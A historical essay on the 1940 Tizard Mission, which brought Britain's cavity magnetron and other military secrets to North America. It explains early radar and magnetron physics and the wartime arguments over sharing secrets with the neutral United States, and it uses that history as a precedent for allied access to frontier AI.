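# The 1940 Tizard Mission and the sharing of frontier military technology with an ally

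## Radar, the cavity magnetron and Britain's position in early 1940

The Tizard Mission was a party of seven British scientists, officers and officials who travelled to Canada and the United States in August and September 1940 with their country's most advanced military secrets. Its leader was Sir Henry Tizard, the scientist who had done most to organise British air defence research. Britain was at war with Germany, while the United States remained neutral until December 1941. The most important item they brought was a cavity magnetron, a vacuum tube that generates strong radio pulses at wavelengths of about 10 centimetres. James Phinney Baxter, the official American historian of wartime science, later called it "the most valuable cargo ever brought to our shores" (quoted in Redhead, 2001, *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada*).

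The Tizard Mission is an obvious precedent for sharing frontier technology with an ally. Britain disclosed a decisive military technology in which it led to a friendly state that had far more factories and no duty to fight, and gained a great deal by doing so. Redhead describes a disclosure that Tizard proposed in exchange for help with technology and production, though people often remember it as a free gift. The question of allied access has now arisen again with AI. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports. Writers on allied access already draw on wartime science: Sofi (2026), in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs*, starts from the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the atomic bomb. The Tizard Mission came earlier,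 and its secrets travelled the other way, from the smaller power to the larger.

### Why the wavelength mattered

Radar finds distant objects by radio echo. A transmitter sends out a short pulse, an aircraft or ship in its path reflects a little of the energy, and a receiver times the return. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so if the echo arrives 100 millionths of a second after the pulse was sent, the round trip was 30 kilometres and the target is 15 kilometres away. The echo is always weak, and its strength falls with the fourth power of the target's distance, because the pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the reflection spreads out again on its way back. Doubling a radar's range therefore takes sixteen times the power, other things being equal.

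Grant's *The Cavity Magnetron designs which enabled WW 2 microwave radar* dates the British work from 26 February 1935, when Robert Watson-Watt used reflected radio waves to detect an aircraft near Daventry in the English Midlands. By September 1939 a line of stations called Chain Home covered the south and east coasts. They worked at wavelengths of 10 to 13 metres and, by Redhead's figures, could detect aircraft at 15,000 feet from about 150 miles away. Their masts stood 100 metres high, according to the Science Museum Group's *Original cavity magnetron*. Chain Home gave good warning of a raid, but a night fighter hunting a single bomber needed its own onboard radar, as did a patrol aircraft looking for a surfaced submarine.

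The size of the antenna stood in the way. An antenna can only squeeze radio waves into a narrow beam if it is many wavelengths across, and a rule of thumb gives the result:

beam width (in degrees) ≈ 70 × wavelength ÷ antenna diameter

A dish 0.75 metres across will fit in the nose of a twin-engined aircraft. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, its beam is 70 × 0.1 ÷ 0.75, or about 9 degrees wide. The airborne sets that Britain was testing in 1939 worked at 1.5 metres. At that wavelength the same formula gives 140 degrees, which is hardly a beam, and an antenna with a 9-degree beam would have to be about 11 metres across, too large for any fighter to carry.

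A broad beam blurred the target's direction and also sent energy downwards, so the ground directly below returned an enormous echo that hid everything arriving after it. Metre-wave airborne radar could therefore detect only targets closer than the aircraft's height above the ground (Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen, *The Cavity Magnetron*, 2013). A crew flying at 3,000 metres could detect nothing more than 3,000 metres away, and this range shrank as they flew lower. A 9-degree beam is only about 800 metres across at 5 kilometres, which narrows the search, and when pointed straight ahead it mostly misses the ground. Edward Bowen, a Welsh physicist who worked on the airborne sets, had urged the move to shorter waves for this reason.

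He lacked a transmitter. In an ordinary radio tube, a current of electrons crosses a gap between electrodes while a varying voltage turns it up and down. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, the voltage goes through three billion cycles a second and reverses while an electron is still crossing the gap. Designers responded by shrinking the tube. *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* (Brittain, 1985) describes tubes of the 1930s with gaps of about five thousandths of an inch, which reached shorter wavelengths but at very low power. Mark Oliphant, the Australian physicist who ran the physics department at Birmingham University, wanted about a kilowatt at 10 centimetres. His group put most of its effort into the klystron, a new American tube that fires a thin beam of electrons through hollow metal chambers. It worked, but nobody could get enough current into such a thin beam.

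### How a cavity magnetron works

The body of a cavity magnetron is a thick copper block with a round hole through the middle. A rod or wire, the cathode, runs along the axis of the hole. A ring of smaller holes, the cavities, surrounds the central one, usually six or eight in the early tubes, and each opens into the centre through a narrow slot. A magnet outside the block produces a field parallel to the cathode, and a power supply holds the copper at several thousand volts positive.

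Heat drives electrons off the cathode, and the voltage pulls them towards the copper block. Without the magnet they would fly straight across and only heat it. The magnetic field bends their paths, and above a certain strength it turns them back before they reach the block. They then drift around the cathode in a rotating cloud. Their drift speed is roughly the electric field divided by the magnetic field (*v* = *E*/*B*), so an engineer can set it by choosing the voltage and the magnet.

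Each cavity is a tuned circuit. The wall of the hole acts as a single-turn coil and the two faces of the slot act as a capacitor. Charge flows back and forth between the faces at a rate that depends on the size of the hole, much as the note of a blown bottle depends on the size of the bottle. Small irregularities in the passing electron cloud are enough to start the cavities oscillating, which produces an alternating electric field across every slot. In the most useful pattern, the fields across neighbouring slots push in opposite directions, one clockwise and the next anticlockwise.

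Now follow an electron that passes a slot at a moment when the field there opposes it. It slows down, and the energy it loses goes into the cavity. Half a cycle later every field has reversed. If the electron has reached the next slot in exactly that time, it meets an opposing field again and gives up more energy. Eric Megaw, the leading British magnetron engineer of the period, set out the condition in his own history of the work. Megaw (1946), in *The High-Power Pulsed Magnetron*, requires the electron to cover the angle between two slots in half a period:

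Ω × T/2 = π/n

Ω is the cloud's rate of rotation, T the period of the oscillation and n the number of pairs of slots. For six cavities, n is 3, so the cloud rotates once every three cycles. At a wavelength of 9.8 centimetres, that is about a billion rotations a second.

For every electron that reaches a slot at the right moment and gives energy to the field, another arrives half a cycle out and is sped up, taking energy from the field. The field still gains more than it loses, because the slowed electrons stay in the tube longer. The fields at the slots also bend the electrons' paths. Megaw explains that the slowed electrons spiral outwards to the copper, giving up energy at slot after slot, while the accelerated ones curve back towards the cathode, where they can take little more. As the slowed electrons move towards the positive copper, they keep drawing energy from the high-voltage supply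 and passing it to the cavities. A small wire loop inside one cavity carries the power out to the antenna. One loop is enough because the cavities are closely coupled and oscillate together.

### Birmingham and Wembley

John Randall and Harry Boot, who built the Birmingham tube, were not magnetron specialists. In the autumn of 1939 Randall was in his mid-thirties, with a career in industry behind him, and Boot was a postgraduate student in his early twenties. Oliphant's group had spent the last weeks of peace at a Chain Home station on the Isle of Wight, and by the time both men were back in Birmingham their colleagues had taken the klystron work. They were given the job of making a detector, but the detector failed. In recollections reprinted in the Defence Electronics History Society's *Transmission Lines* (2017), they describe turning in November to combining the klystron with the magnetron.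 The klystron's solid copper resonators lost little energy and shed heat well, and the magnetron could take a large current because it needed no thin beam. They thought it lucky that they had no time to read everything in print on magnetrons, since the competing theories would have confused them.

The shape of the cavity came from the wire loop with a small gap that Heinrich Hertz used to detect radio waves when he first demonstrated them in the 1880s. Randall had bought a translation of Hertz's *Electric Waves* in an Aberystwyth bookshop that summer. Such a loop, extended lengthways, becomes a cylinder with a slot along one side, which a workshop can make with a drill and a saw. A 1902 calculation gave the natural wavelength of a loop as 7.94 times its diameter. Randall and Boot wanted a wavelength of about 10 centimetres and drilled holes 12 millimetres in diameter, for which the formula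 gives 9.5 centimetres.

Randall and Boot switched on their cavity magnetron on 21 February 1940. Sealing wax held it together, a pump ran continuously to keep the vacuum, and a large electromagnet supplied the field. The cathode was the thickest tungsten wire for which they had a transformer. The output was strong enough to make the air glow at the terminal, and measurements soon gave about 400 watts at 9.8 centimetres. Megaw recorded only about 150 watts at 9.9 centimetres when he first saw the tube in April. Neither account explains the difference, and power measurement at such wavelengths was still crude. Ciardiello's *The Development of the British Cavity Magnetron* puts the 400 watts at about ten times what Oliphant's klystrons could then produce, so even Megaw's figure was several times the klystrons' output. Engineers in the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan had designed or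 built cavity magnetrons earlier, almost certainly without Randall and Boot's knowledge, but none of those had led to a radar set in service.

The Birmingham magnetron was water-cooled and attached to a vacuum pump, so it could not go into an aircraft. Megaw, who worked at Wembley in the research laboratories of GEC, a British electrical firm unconnected to the American General Electric, changed nearly everything except the ring of cavities. He closed the block with flat copper ends sealed with gold wire, which let the magnet's poles sit about an inch and a half apart instead of five inches. A 6-pound permanent magnet was then strong enough. He also cooled the tube with air instead of water and ran it in pulses, which allowed very high power in each burst while the average stayed low. Pulses suit radar because the set must stop transmitting to detect the echo.

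Pulses of that strength needed a cathode that could release a great many electrons at once. Henri Gutton, an engineer in Paris, had found that a thick, oxide-coated cathode would survive inside a magnetron, which most specialists doubted. On 8 May 1940, two days before Germany attacked France, his colleague Maurice Ponte brought samples to Wembley with the French government's permission. The magnetron that Britain took to America therefore already contained a secret that France had shared as an ally.

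Megaw first ran his design, the E1189, on 29 June 1940 and got about a kilowatt. Within two weeks he measured about 10 kilowatts, and he estimated more than 15 at the highest settings. The 10-kilowatt test used bursts of 30 millionths of a second, fifty times a second, so the average output was about 15 watts. It still needed an electromagnet, so Megaw redesigned the tube with eight cavities around a wider central hole. The new version gave a similar output with the 6-pound magnet. By the middle of August an experimental 10-centimetre set had picked up echoes from an aircraft, as Blanchard and colleagues record.

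There is some dispute over who deserves the credit. Ciardiello, who owns one of Megaw's laboratory prototypes, argues that the Birmingham tube might have remained a curiosity without Megaw, and notes that the E1189 was running before anybody had tested the sealed copies of Randall and Boot's design. The dates support Ciardiello on the engineering, but they do not show that Megaw would have arrived at the copper block by himself. In March 1940 he was still designing a four-segment glass magnetron for about half a kilowatt.

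### Neutrality, dollars and factories

Britain therefore had a tube that nobody else could match but very little capacity to exploit it. According to Redhead, GEC and a second firm, British Thomson-Houston, had made about 2,000 magnetrons by the end of 1941. That was respectable for a new device, but few for a war in which every night fighter, escort ship and patrol aircraft could use a radar set. British war industry was already running hard and depended on American materials, components and machine tools to reach full output, while the United States had industrial capacity to spare.

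Under American neutrality law, a country at war could buy American arms only if it paid cash and carried them away in non-American ships, and American merchant ships could not enter the combat zones. When Washington released more than half a million old rifles and 85,000 machine guns in the summer of 1940, Britain paid for them and British and Allied ships brought them over. The chapter *Lend-Lease* in the British official history uses reports from Lord Lothian, the ambassador in Washington, to describe the American opinion behind the law. Isolationists thought the country should do nothing to offend Hitler. Others sympathised with Britain but expected it to lose, and saw no sense in sending machine tools to be bombed or captured. After the German victories of May and June, most Americans accepted that Britain stood between them and danger, but many doubted that it would hold out for long.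 Lothian reported a real change only in the autumn, after the Battle of Britain.

That doubt mattered for secrets as well as machine tools. A government that expects a friendly country to be defeated has reason to collect that country's technology quickly and keep its own at home.

A shortage of dollars also constrained Britain. For the first nine months of the war it kept its ships away from American ports where possible to save dollars. It dropped that policy after the evacuation from Dunkirk, trusting that the United States would find some way to help once the money ran out. Winston Churchill, prime minister from 10 May, warned President Franklin Roosevelt within days that this would happen, and in July a British Treasury official gave Washington precise figures. By the end of the year Britain's commitments in the United States came to nearly $10 billion, far more than its total assets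 there.

Placing an order did not guarantee delivery either. The American armed services disliked tying up factories to make British-pattern weapons that their own forces would never use, and the argument over types caused months of delay in 1940. British departments feared that if they ordered too many finished weapons, the Americans would hold back the machine tools that British factories needed. A device like the magnetron could at least avoid the first problem, because American forces would want centimetric radar for themselves and American factories would therefore have good reason to build it.

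Britain had already learned from Canada that sharing a technology achieved little without money to develop it. In March 1939 the Air Ministry told the governments of the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the Commonwealth, about radar under a pledge of secrecy. The head of Canada's National Research Council asked his government for $105,000 to start work but received nothing. The council found less than $6,000 from other funds, and its radio section had five scientists when war broke out.

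Tizard, born in 1885, was Rector of Imperial College, the science and engineering college in London, and had chaired the Aeronautical Research Committee since 1933. In 1935 he also became chairman of a new committee on the scientific survey of air defence, which did more than any other body to start and advance British radar. By 1939 he was chief scientific adviser to the Air Ministry. Few people knew better what British laboratories had invented, or how little of it British industry could make in time. By early 1940 he was urging the government to share its military secrets with the United States and Canada in return for help with technology and production.

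## Proposals to share and objections to them, autumn 1939 to June 1940

Tizard's proposal had a precedent. According to a review of David Zimmerman's history of the mission, *Top Secret Exchange*, British and French scientists passed what they had learned in the First World War to American colleagues while the United States was still neutral, and were still doing so in 1919. Intelligence sharing between Britain and America shrank to almost nothing soon afterwards, and the two navies spent much of the next twenty years as competitors.

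In May 1938 Britain asked the United States for early models of the B-17, a new American heavy bomber. The US Army Air Corps objected, according to *Aid to Britain Versus Rearming of America*, a chapter of the US Army's official history. The Army's Chief of Staff, General Malin Craig, agreed anyway, on condition that the order did not delay American deliveries and the aircraft went only to England. But Britain received no B-17s until 1941. In January 1939 a French purchasing mission got permission, against the War Department's wishes, to negotiate for a secret new aircraft, and members of Congress were angry when the news came out. After that, American officials could expect to be held accountable for releasing secrets.

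### The Norden bombsight

The American device that Britain most wanted was the Norden bombsight, which aimed bombs from high altitude. A bomb keeps the forward speed of the aircraft that drops it, so the crew must release it well short of the target, at a point that depends on height, speed and wind. The Norden calculated that point mechanically, and gyroscopes kept the sight level while the aircraft pitched and rolled. At 5,000 metres, a tilt of one degree moves the aiming point by nearly 90 metres. Neville Chamberlain, then prime minister, asked Roosevelt for the sight in August 1939, shortly before the war began, and Roosevelt refused.

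British officials also considered what they could trade for the Norden bombsight, and asdic, their system for detecting submarines by sound, was one possibility. The Norden had started as a US Navy project, and the US Navy could use a better way of finding submarines. But the Admiralty would have given up exclusive knowledge of its main defence against U-boats so that the Air Ministry's bombers could aim better, and if the details had leaked, German submarine captains would have learned the system's blind spots. The two governments made no such deal.

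In June 1940 George Pirie, the British air attaché in Washington, reported to Lothian a new argument for obtaining the American Norden bombsight (Pirie, 1940, *Covering note and aide-mémoire*). He had heard from London that British scientists had stabilised their own automatic bombsight, and that on the test ranges it now did as well as the Americans said theirs did. He had been telling senators and congressmen that if the British sight was as good as the Norden, there was no longer any reason to withhold the Norden. They first suspected a new ruse for getting hold of it. Pirie thought Britain might let the American air attachés in London examine the British sight and accept their verdict.

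Britain still wanted the Norden because its own sight would take a long time to produce. *Norden Bomb Sight* (1940), an aide-mémoire of 26 June for Lothian's next talk with the President, asks whether Washington would release some Nordens if an American expert agreed that the British sight was their equal. If not, it asks for the stabilising unit alone, so that the RAF could mount an existing sight on it. It adds that even out-of-date Nordens would be far better than unstabilised sights. It also raises the suspicion that drawings of the Norden had left on the German liner *Bremen* the previous September, since German high-altitude bombing had lately become very accurate. It complains that Britain could not get a sight as good as the one the Germans were using against it, for fear that the Germans might discover the design.

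Pirie's difficulty arises in any barter of secrets, because a buyer cannot judge a secret without seeing it, and once he has seen it he has much less reason to give anything for it. The congressmen had only Pirie's word for the British sight, so they discounted it. Britain could prove its claim only by showing them the sight before it got anything in return.

It did not help that Roosevelt declined in March 1940 to make a general rule about which weapons could go abroad and said he would decide disputed cases individually. Britain therefore had to ask for items one by one, and each was something an American service wanted to keep. Britain did get aircraft, because the Army gained from the sales. General George Marshall, who had succeeded Craig as Chief of Staff, accepted later delivery of some of the Army's own aircraft when this would enlarge the factories and get him improved models. By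 contrast, the American services stood to gain little from supplying the RAF with a few bombsights.

Roosevelt refused the Norden again when Tizard asked for it that summer. The American position softened in the autumn, although accounts of what Britain received differ. *American Bombsights for Britain*, a press report from Washington dated 31 October, says that the US Army was releasing a gyroscopic bombsight made by Sperry, another American firm. Two weeks later Dominion's *U.S. Bombsight* (1940), in a New Zealand newspaper, described an outmoded type, less accurate than the secret one, and said that two had gone to Britain aboard a destroyer for experiments. Both reports may describe the same sight. In early November the Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, announced that Britain would get every second B-17, bombsight included. The idea was his own, and when he put it to Roosevelt, the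 President told him to help the British all he could. The arrangement involved no British secrets and came about because Roosevelt now wanted Britain to have the aircraft.

### Hill in Washington

Tizard had already started on a different approach in November 1939, when he asked A. V. Hill to go to Washington as a scientific adviser to Pirie. Hill, a physiologist, had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the heat that muscles produce, but he also knew a good deal about weapons. In the First World War he had run a group of mathematicians who measured where anti-aircraft shells burst and found that the official gunsights were badly wrong. He had served on Tizard's air defence committee from 1935. He was now joint secretary of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and had many friends in American laboratories. Officially he would help Pirie with inventions and technical questions,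 but Tizard described the real aim as "bringing American scientists into the war before their Government" (Katz, 1978, *Archibald Vivian Hill*).

The posting took more than three months to arrange. In an account published in May 1941 and reprinted in *The Ethical Dilemma of Science and Other Writings*, Hill (1960) describes officials puzzling first over his rank and then over his pay. Cambridge University elected him to Parliament in February 1940, which complicated matters further by making Americans suspicious of him when he arrived. Katz says he left that month, but Hill says March, which is more likely because he took the parliamentary oath on 27 February.

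The American scientists Hill met were ready to do whatever they could, but Navy and War Department secrecy rules limited them to minor help. Friends working on military projects plainly knew things they could not tell him. At a party, a US Navy officer took him by the arm and asked why the two countries could not co-operate, since Hill knew perfectly well that the Americans were not on the other side. Hill agreed, but had no idea how to convince people in London.

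Hill soon decided that piecemeal requests were useless and that Britain should offer a full exchange of scientific and technical information. Someone in "high authority", whom he does not name, assured him that the President would agree. Lothian cabled the Foreign Office for permission to approach Roosevelt. Hill and Pirie cabled and wrote to the Air Ministry, and the British Purchasing Commission, which bought arms in America, also took up the idea. After seven weeks none of them had received a reply.

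Hill visited Ottawa in April and found Canada's National Research Council even more frustrated than he had expected, because so little information came from London. The council had struggled to start radar work on almost no money. Hill asked for the Cambridge physicist R. H. Fowler to go there as liaison officer, and the British High Commissioner sent the same request, but nothing happened. By late May Hill had concluded that he could do more by going home and making a nuisance of himself, which he thought he could do better than most people because he was a Member of Parliament.

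Back in London in June, Hill wrote a memorandum that reached the Prime Minister. Katz quotes its warning that Britain's "impudent assumption of superiority" might help to lose the war. Hill wrote that the Service departments of both countries had the same "fetish of secrecy", and that the only way round it was a frank offer to exchange information and experience. In another paper he proposed that Britain give the Americans any information they wanted without condition. "The exchange would follow naturally," he wrote.

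Hill wanted a general interchange, in which Britain would share its secrets in every field without bargaining over each one, and expect a return. This would at least have avoided Pirie's problem, because the Americans could see what they were getting. Officers in each country were guarding their secrets partly because the other country's officers were doing the same, and an unconditional offer would remove that reason for the Americans. But the plan depended on the Americans reciprocating, and Hill had little reason to expect this. He had the goodwill of scientists and a second-hand assurance about the President, while the War and Navy Departments, which controlled the secrets, had promised nothing.

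### The objections

Influential people in London disagreed with Hill, and some of their reasons were reasonable. Oliver (1996), in another review of *Top Secret Exchange*, names Churchill as an outspoken sceptic and describes a wider belief that German intelligence could easily learn American secrets. The United States was neutral, Germany had an embassy in Washington, and Congress argued about secret aircraft in public. Radar was also unusually vulnerable to leaks. The pulse that reaches a submarine is far stronger than the echo that returns to the aircraft, so a submarine with a receiver for the right wavelength can detect the radar well before the radar detects it, and dive. Even knowing only that Britain was using a wavelength of 10 centimetres would have helped an enemy.

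Hill replied that he expected the Americans to guard the information carefully, but even if a little more leaked, he thought it more important to be a year ahead of the enemy than to hide what Britain had been doing six months earlier. A leak does serious damage only if the enemy can act on it before the weapon has had most of its effect or been replaced by something better. Hill said the Service departments took this view too, and that serving officers tended to blame leaks on politicians and their lady friends.

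Later evidence supports both sides. The sceptics were right that American secrets could reach Berlin. Hermann Lang, an inspector at the Norden factory in New York, gave German intelligence drawings of the bombsight in the late 1930s, and an American court convicted him in 1941. So the aide-mémoire's author was probably right that the Germans had the design, even if he was wrong about the *Bremen*. German engineers instead got the magnetron from a British bomber that came down near Rotterdam in February 1943, nearly two and a half years after Tizard's party took one to Washington. By then Britain had accepted the risk of capture to use the device over enemy territory. Hill's argument from time holds up well for the magnetron, though he could not have known in 1940 that American security would be good enough.

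Many of the same people doubted, with some reason, that the Americans had much to teach. Britain had been working on air defence under the threat of German bombing since 1935 and had been at war since September 1939. The US Army was at peace and had few modern weapons, and Congress had kept it short of money for two decades. Watson-Watt, the pioneer of British radar, also opposed sharing its secrets, according to Bournemouth University's *The Tizzard Mission*. His reasons may have been different, but radar was the field in which Britain had the strongest grounds for thinking it was ahead.

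Hill thought this missed the point, because Britain lacked capacity. He was interested in the research laboratories of the large American corporations, which worked closely with the companies' development and production departments. In 1941 he wrote that American scientists had learned whatever the rest of the world could show them and made more use of engineering and large-scale industry than the British did. Britain would offer its experience of using new equipment in battle, which the Americans lacked.

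The claim of superiority, in hindsight the weakest argument against sharing, was also hard to reconcile with what Britain was doing at the time. Its diplomats were pressing for an American bombsight and its purchasing agents were buying American aircraft. Even the magnetron drew on American work, since Randall and Boot had taken the idea of solid copper resonators from the klystron. The US Army and Navy had also both built working radar sets of their own by 1940. The people who thought the Americans had little to offer were judging research they had not seen, because neither country was telling the other what it had.

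The British government had a better reason for insisting on a quid pro quo. Britain was running out of dollars, and its secrets were among the few things it owned that the Americans might want and that cost nothing to ship. The United States had no duty to fight. If Britain gave away radar first and asked for destroyers, aircraft or credit afterwards, it would have one less thing to offer and could not take the disclosure back.

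Supporters of sharing replied that the cavity magnetron was losing its value as an asset. Engineers in three other countries had already designed or built cavity magnetrons, and an American laboratory might have made a good one at any time. Piecemeal trading had also produced very little. Britain had tried to get the Norden bombsight, but by June 1940 it had received no bombsight of any kind. Still, on the evidence available that spring, the sceptics had the stronger case on this point. Hill was asking the government to risk its best secrets on American good faith a few weeks after the American services had shown him how little they would share. The approach succeeded in the autumn, but it might well have failed.

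Sharing also raised a commercial worry. British firms had patented some of the technology the government would disclose, or developed it with their own engineers, and they expected to compete with American companies after the war. Megaw's magnetron, for example, was a GEC design. If American manufacturers received the drawings, they could build the tube in far larger numbers and use that experience to gain a lead in the peacetime market. This happened to some extent, since the American firm Raytheon made magnetrons during the war and used them in the first microwave ovens soon afterwards. But British factories could not make nearly enough magnetrons, so keeping the design at home would have protected a future market while depriving the forces of radar sets they needed immediately. The two governments dealt with the patents later, in an interchange agreement of August 1942, which suggests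 that the problem was real but not urgent.

It is less clear how far the departments themselves stood in the way, because Hill's statements conflict. In June 1940 he accused the Service departments of making a fetish of secrecy. In the account he published in May 1941, he described them as "glad enough to take part" and blamed "high political personages". He may have softened his criticism once the exchange was running and he had to work with those departments, or they may have changed their minds during June. The second explanation fits the dates better. Churchill, himself a sceptic, was the minister in charge of the Admiralty until 10 May. The Air Ministry was divided. Tizard was its chief scientific adviser and it had sent Hill to Washington, yet it left Hill's cables unanswered for seven weeks while it pressed for the Norden bombsight.

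### After the fall of France

When France asked for an armistice on 17 June 1940, Britain lost an ally that had been supplying ideas as well as soldiers, including the cathode that made Megaw's magnetron practical. Before the collapse, Hill had argued that bombing might disrupt long-range research and delay new equipment between prototype and production, and that some of this work should move to Canada and, if possible, the United States. The problem became urgent once German bombers were based in northern France, much closer to British laboratories.

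The defeat also weakened the case for holding secrets back as bargaining counters. Britain could trade them later only if it survived, and a successful German invasion would capture its laboratories and magnetrons. Fear of leaks also lost some of its force, even among people who were still haggling. The bombsight aide-mémoire stated that, "with the turn the war has taken", it hardly mattered whether the enemy now tried to adopt a new design. This referred to an American secret, but the reasoning applied equally to British ones.

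In Washington the effect was mixed. Hill thought Americans had suddenly realised that the Royal Navy had protected their isolation for a century. In June Roosevelt set up the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a civilian body with its own money for war research. Its head was the engineer Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington. Hill knew that Bush and other members favoured working with Britain, so an offer would now go to people who had a reason to accept it and the funds to use it.

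The US Army, however, became more protective of its equipment. On 22 May Marshall reported that the Air Corps had 160 fighters for 260 pilots, and 52 of the 136 heavy bombers it needed. In mid-June, when Roosevelt raised the idea of sending Britain a dozen B-17s, Marshall told him that the War Department officers concerned unanimously opposed it. Later in the year, while considering another request for bombers, he remarked that if Britain collapsed there were "certain things of theirs we can seize", but that trained pilots were not among them. Sharing information was easier because it did not take equipment from American squadrons. The defeat of France therefore made Hill's proposal more promising, even as it made requests for finished weapons harder to grant.

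When Hill got home, he found both of his plans stalled, the Canadian one for no good reason that he could discover and the American one in what he called "tedious arguments about secrecy". Edward Appleton, the physicist who headed the government's Department of Scientific and Industrial Research, soon cleared the way for the Canadian plan, and Fowler left for Ottawa. The American plan needed ministers' approval, and Churchill was still reluctant.

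## The decision to send the mission and its terms, July and August 1940

Ministers gave way within weeks of Hill's return. On 8 July 1940 Lothian offered Roosevelt an exchange of secret technical information. Churchill agreed, hesitated and agreed again before Tizard left for North America in mid-August.

The new policy was a smaller step for the departments than for ministers, because British officials had already told the Americans a good deal. The War Office gave American officers information about all its equipment that had reached production. The Admiralty had set up a committee to manage what it told American visitors, and the Ministry of Aircraft Production, created in May, had a special department to handle requests for secret information and prototypes. Nobody co-ordinated the three departments, so an American officer might learn more from one than from another. A rule like the War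 Office's also excluded the newest technology, such as Megaw's magnetron, which was still a laboratory device when Lothian wrote.

### The offer and the American reply

On 3 July Lothian gave the State Department a list of the help Britain wanted from the United States. Five days later he wrote to Roosevelt and, according to Benson's *The Origin of U.S.-British Communications Intelligence Cooperation (1940-41)*, suggested a broad exchange of secrets, especially in the "radio field", a term that then covered radar.

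In the part of the note reproduced in *World War II British scientific establishment*, Lothian proposed sending "a small secret British mission" of "two or three Service officers and civilian scientists" to talk to American Army and Navy experts. He presented this as a way to keep the information from the enemy. He said the British government "would greatly appreciate it" if the United States would reciprocate once it had the full details of any British equipment or devices.

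Britain would therefore show its devices first. This dealt with the difficulty Pirie had met over the bombsight, because American experts would examine the devices themselves before deciding what they were worth. But if the Americans looked at everything and offered nothing in return, London would have no agreement to appeal to.

Roosevelt liked the proposal and told the War and Navy Departments to work out the details. On 22 July, two weeks after the diplomatic note, General Sherman Miles, the head of Army intelligence, became the Army's co-ordinator for the exchange. London had been slower in the spring, when Hill waited seven weeks without getting a reply.

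Leaving the details to the services was in effect a condition, because the officers who had guarded American secrets from Hill would now decide what to show Tizard and could hold some things back. Roosevelt still refused to share the Norden bombsight. The US Navy was also wary of working with Britain on codes and had turned down a British approach in June.

American officials also feared that if Britain were defeated, Germany would obtain whatever the United States had told London. In early August Roosevelt's government sent its own mission to Britain. General George Strong of the Army staff, General Delos Emmons of the Air Corps and Admiral Robert Ghormley held technical discussions, learned British war plans and judged whether the country could hold out. Benson notes that Ghormley, at least, received his instructions from Roosevelt in person. Both governments worried that shared secrets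 would reach Germany, the British because of German agents in the neutral United States and the Americans because Germany might occupy Britain.

### Churchill's changes of mind

As First Lord of the Admiralty until May, Churchill had been responsible for asdic, the secret that officials had considered trading for the Norden bombsight. Oliver, summarising Zimmerman's history, describes London's approach before the mission as a strict quid pro quo. Churchill, who expected any secret given to the Americans to reach Berlin, took the same approach. He was thinking about the subject well before Hill came home. The Churchill Archives Centre (1940) holds a letter of 21 May, eleven days after he became prime minister, to A. V. Alexander, his successor at the Admiralty, on the exchange of technical information with the United States.

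By early July Churchill had accepted an exchange in principle, since Lothian made the offer in the government's name, but he then drew back. Accounts of the mission cite a minute, or short written instruction, that he sent in July to General Hastings Ismay, the head of his defence office, opposing the handover of secrets while the United States stayed out of the war. *Their Finest Hour* (Churchill, 1949) prints a long series of his minutes from that July, many of them to Ismay, but not this one, so it cannot be used to confirm the minute's wording or exact date. If he wrote it after 8 July, he was having second thoughts about an offer that his ambassador had already made and the President had welcomed.

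The memoirs contain evidence against the belief that Britain had little to learn. On 29 June Churchill wrote to the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann, his closest scientific adviser, about rockets aimed by radar and fitted with a proximity fuze, which would detonate them as they passed an aircraft. He called this combination the "supreme immediate aim" of air defence and complained that the solution seemed to baffle British scientists although they were close to it. A few weeks later the Army wanted Tizard to question the Americans about the proximity fuze, among other subjects.

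On 3 August, a week or two before Tizard left, Churchill went much further than Lothian's note required. German aircraft and submarines were wearing down Britain's destroyer force. Four destroyers had been sunk and seven damaged in ten days, and he was pressing Roosevelt for fifty or sixty old American ones. To help get them, he told Lothian by telegram that Britain would also give the neutral US Navy a number of asdic sets, help to install them and explain how they worked.

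Oliver, citing Zimmerman, reports that the mission's fate was uncertain until Tizard left. Churchill finally cleared it by approving Tizard's instructions and the list of secrets he would disclose. The instructions were as broad as Hill could have wanted.

Zimmerman reasonably calls Churchill's role inconsistent. Churchill authorised an unconditional offer, argued against giving secrets to a neutral and then approved almost complete disclosure. In the same weeks he brought asdic into a negotiation about destroyers. Still, he tended to be most cautious when he thought about what the Germans might do with a secret, and most generous when he needed something from Roosevelt quickly. Zimmerman argues that military events helped push him into the decision, and the documents of early August support that explanation better than they support a change in his opinion of American security.

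### Tizard's instructions and his party

Tizard was free to go because his air defence committee had stopped work in June and Churchill relied on Lindemann for scientific advice. He knew most of the government's scientific secrets but had lost much of his influence over how Britain used them.

Tizard's terms of reference were to "give all assistance I can on behalf of the British Government" to help the American armed forces reach "the highest level of technical efficiency". He summed up the policy as "to tell them what they want to know". He was also to obtain information, but this was not to be a bargaining point, so he could answer American officers' questions without first settling what they would tell him in return.

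The party grew from the two or three people in Lothian's note to seven. Each service supplied an officer: Brigadier F. C. Wallace for the Army, Captain H. W. Faulkner for the Navy and Group Captain F. L. Pearce for the RAF. The scientists were Bowen, the leading expert on airborne radar, and John Cockcroft, a Cambridge physicist working for the Ministry of Supply, who with Ernest Walton had split the atomic nucleus in 1932. Arthur Woodward-Nutt of the Ministry of Aircraft Production was the secretary. Half of the six men who accompanied Tizard were therefore serving officers, though WETA's *The Tizard Mission* (2015) calls the six military scientists. The physicists could explain how a set worked, and the officers could add the battle experience that Hill had wanted Britain to offer, such as what went wrong with the set at night in bad weather.

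Eight to ten British missions were operating in North America that summer, and Lothian reported that the Americans were bewildered. Churchill asked for a list of the missions and then demanded that they be tidied up. Most had come to buy weapons or arrange their manufacture. Tizard's group dealt with information, which made it easier to talk about a device without discussing a contract.

### What Britain held back

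The list that Churchill approved covered every field of warfare and included jet propulsion, although no British jet aircraft had yet flown. The greatest omission was Enigma, the machine the German armed forces used to encipher their radio messages. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, north of London, were reading some of these messages. Benson calls this codebreaking Britain's greatest secret. Britain disclosed it to a few named American officers only in early 1941, with Churchill's approval.

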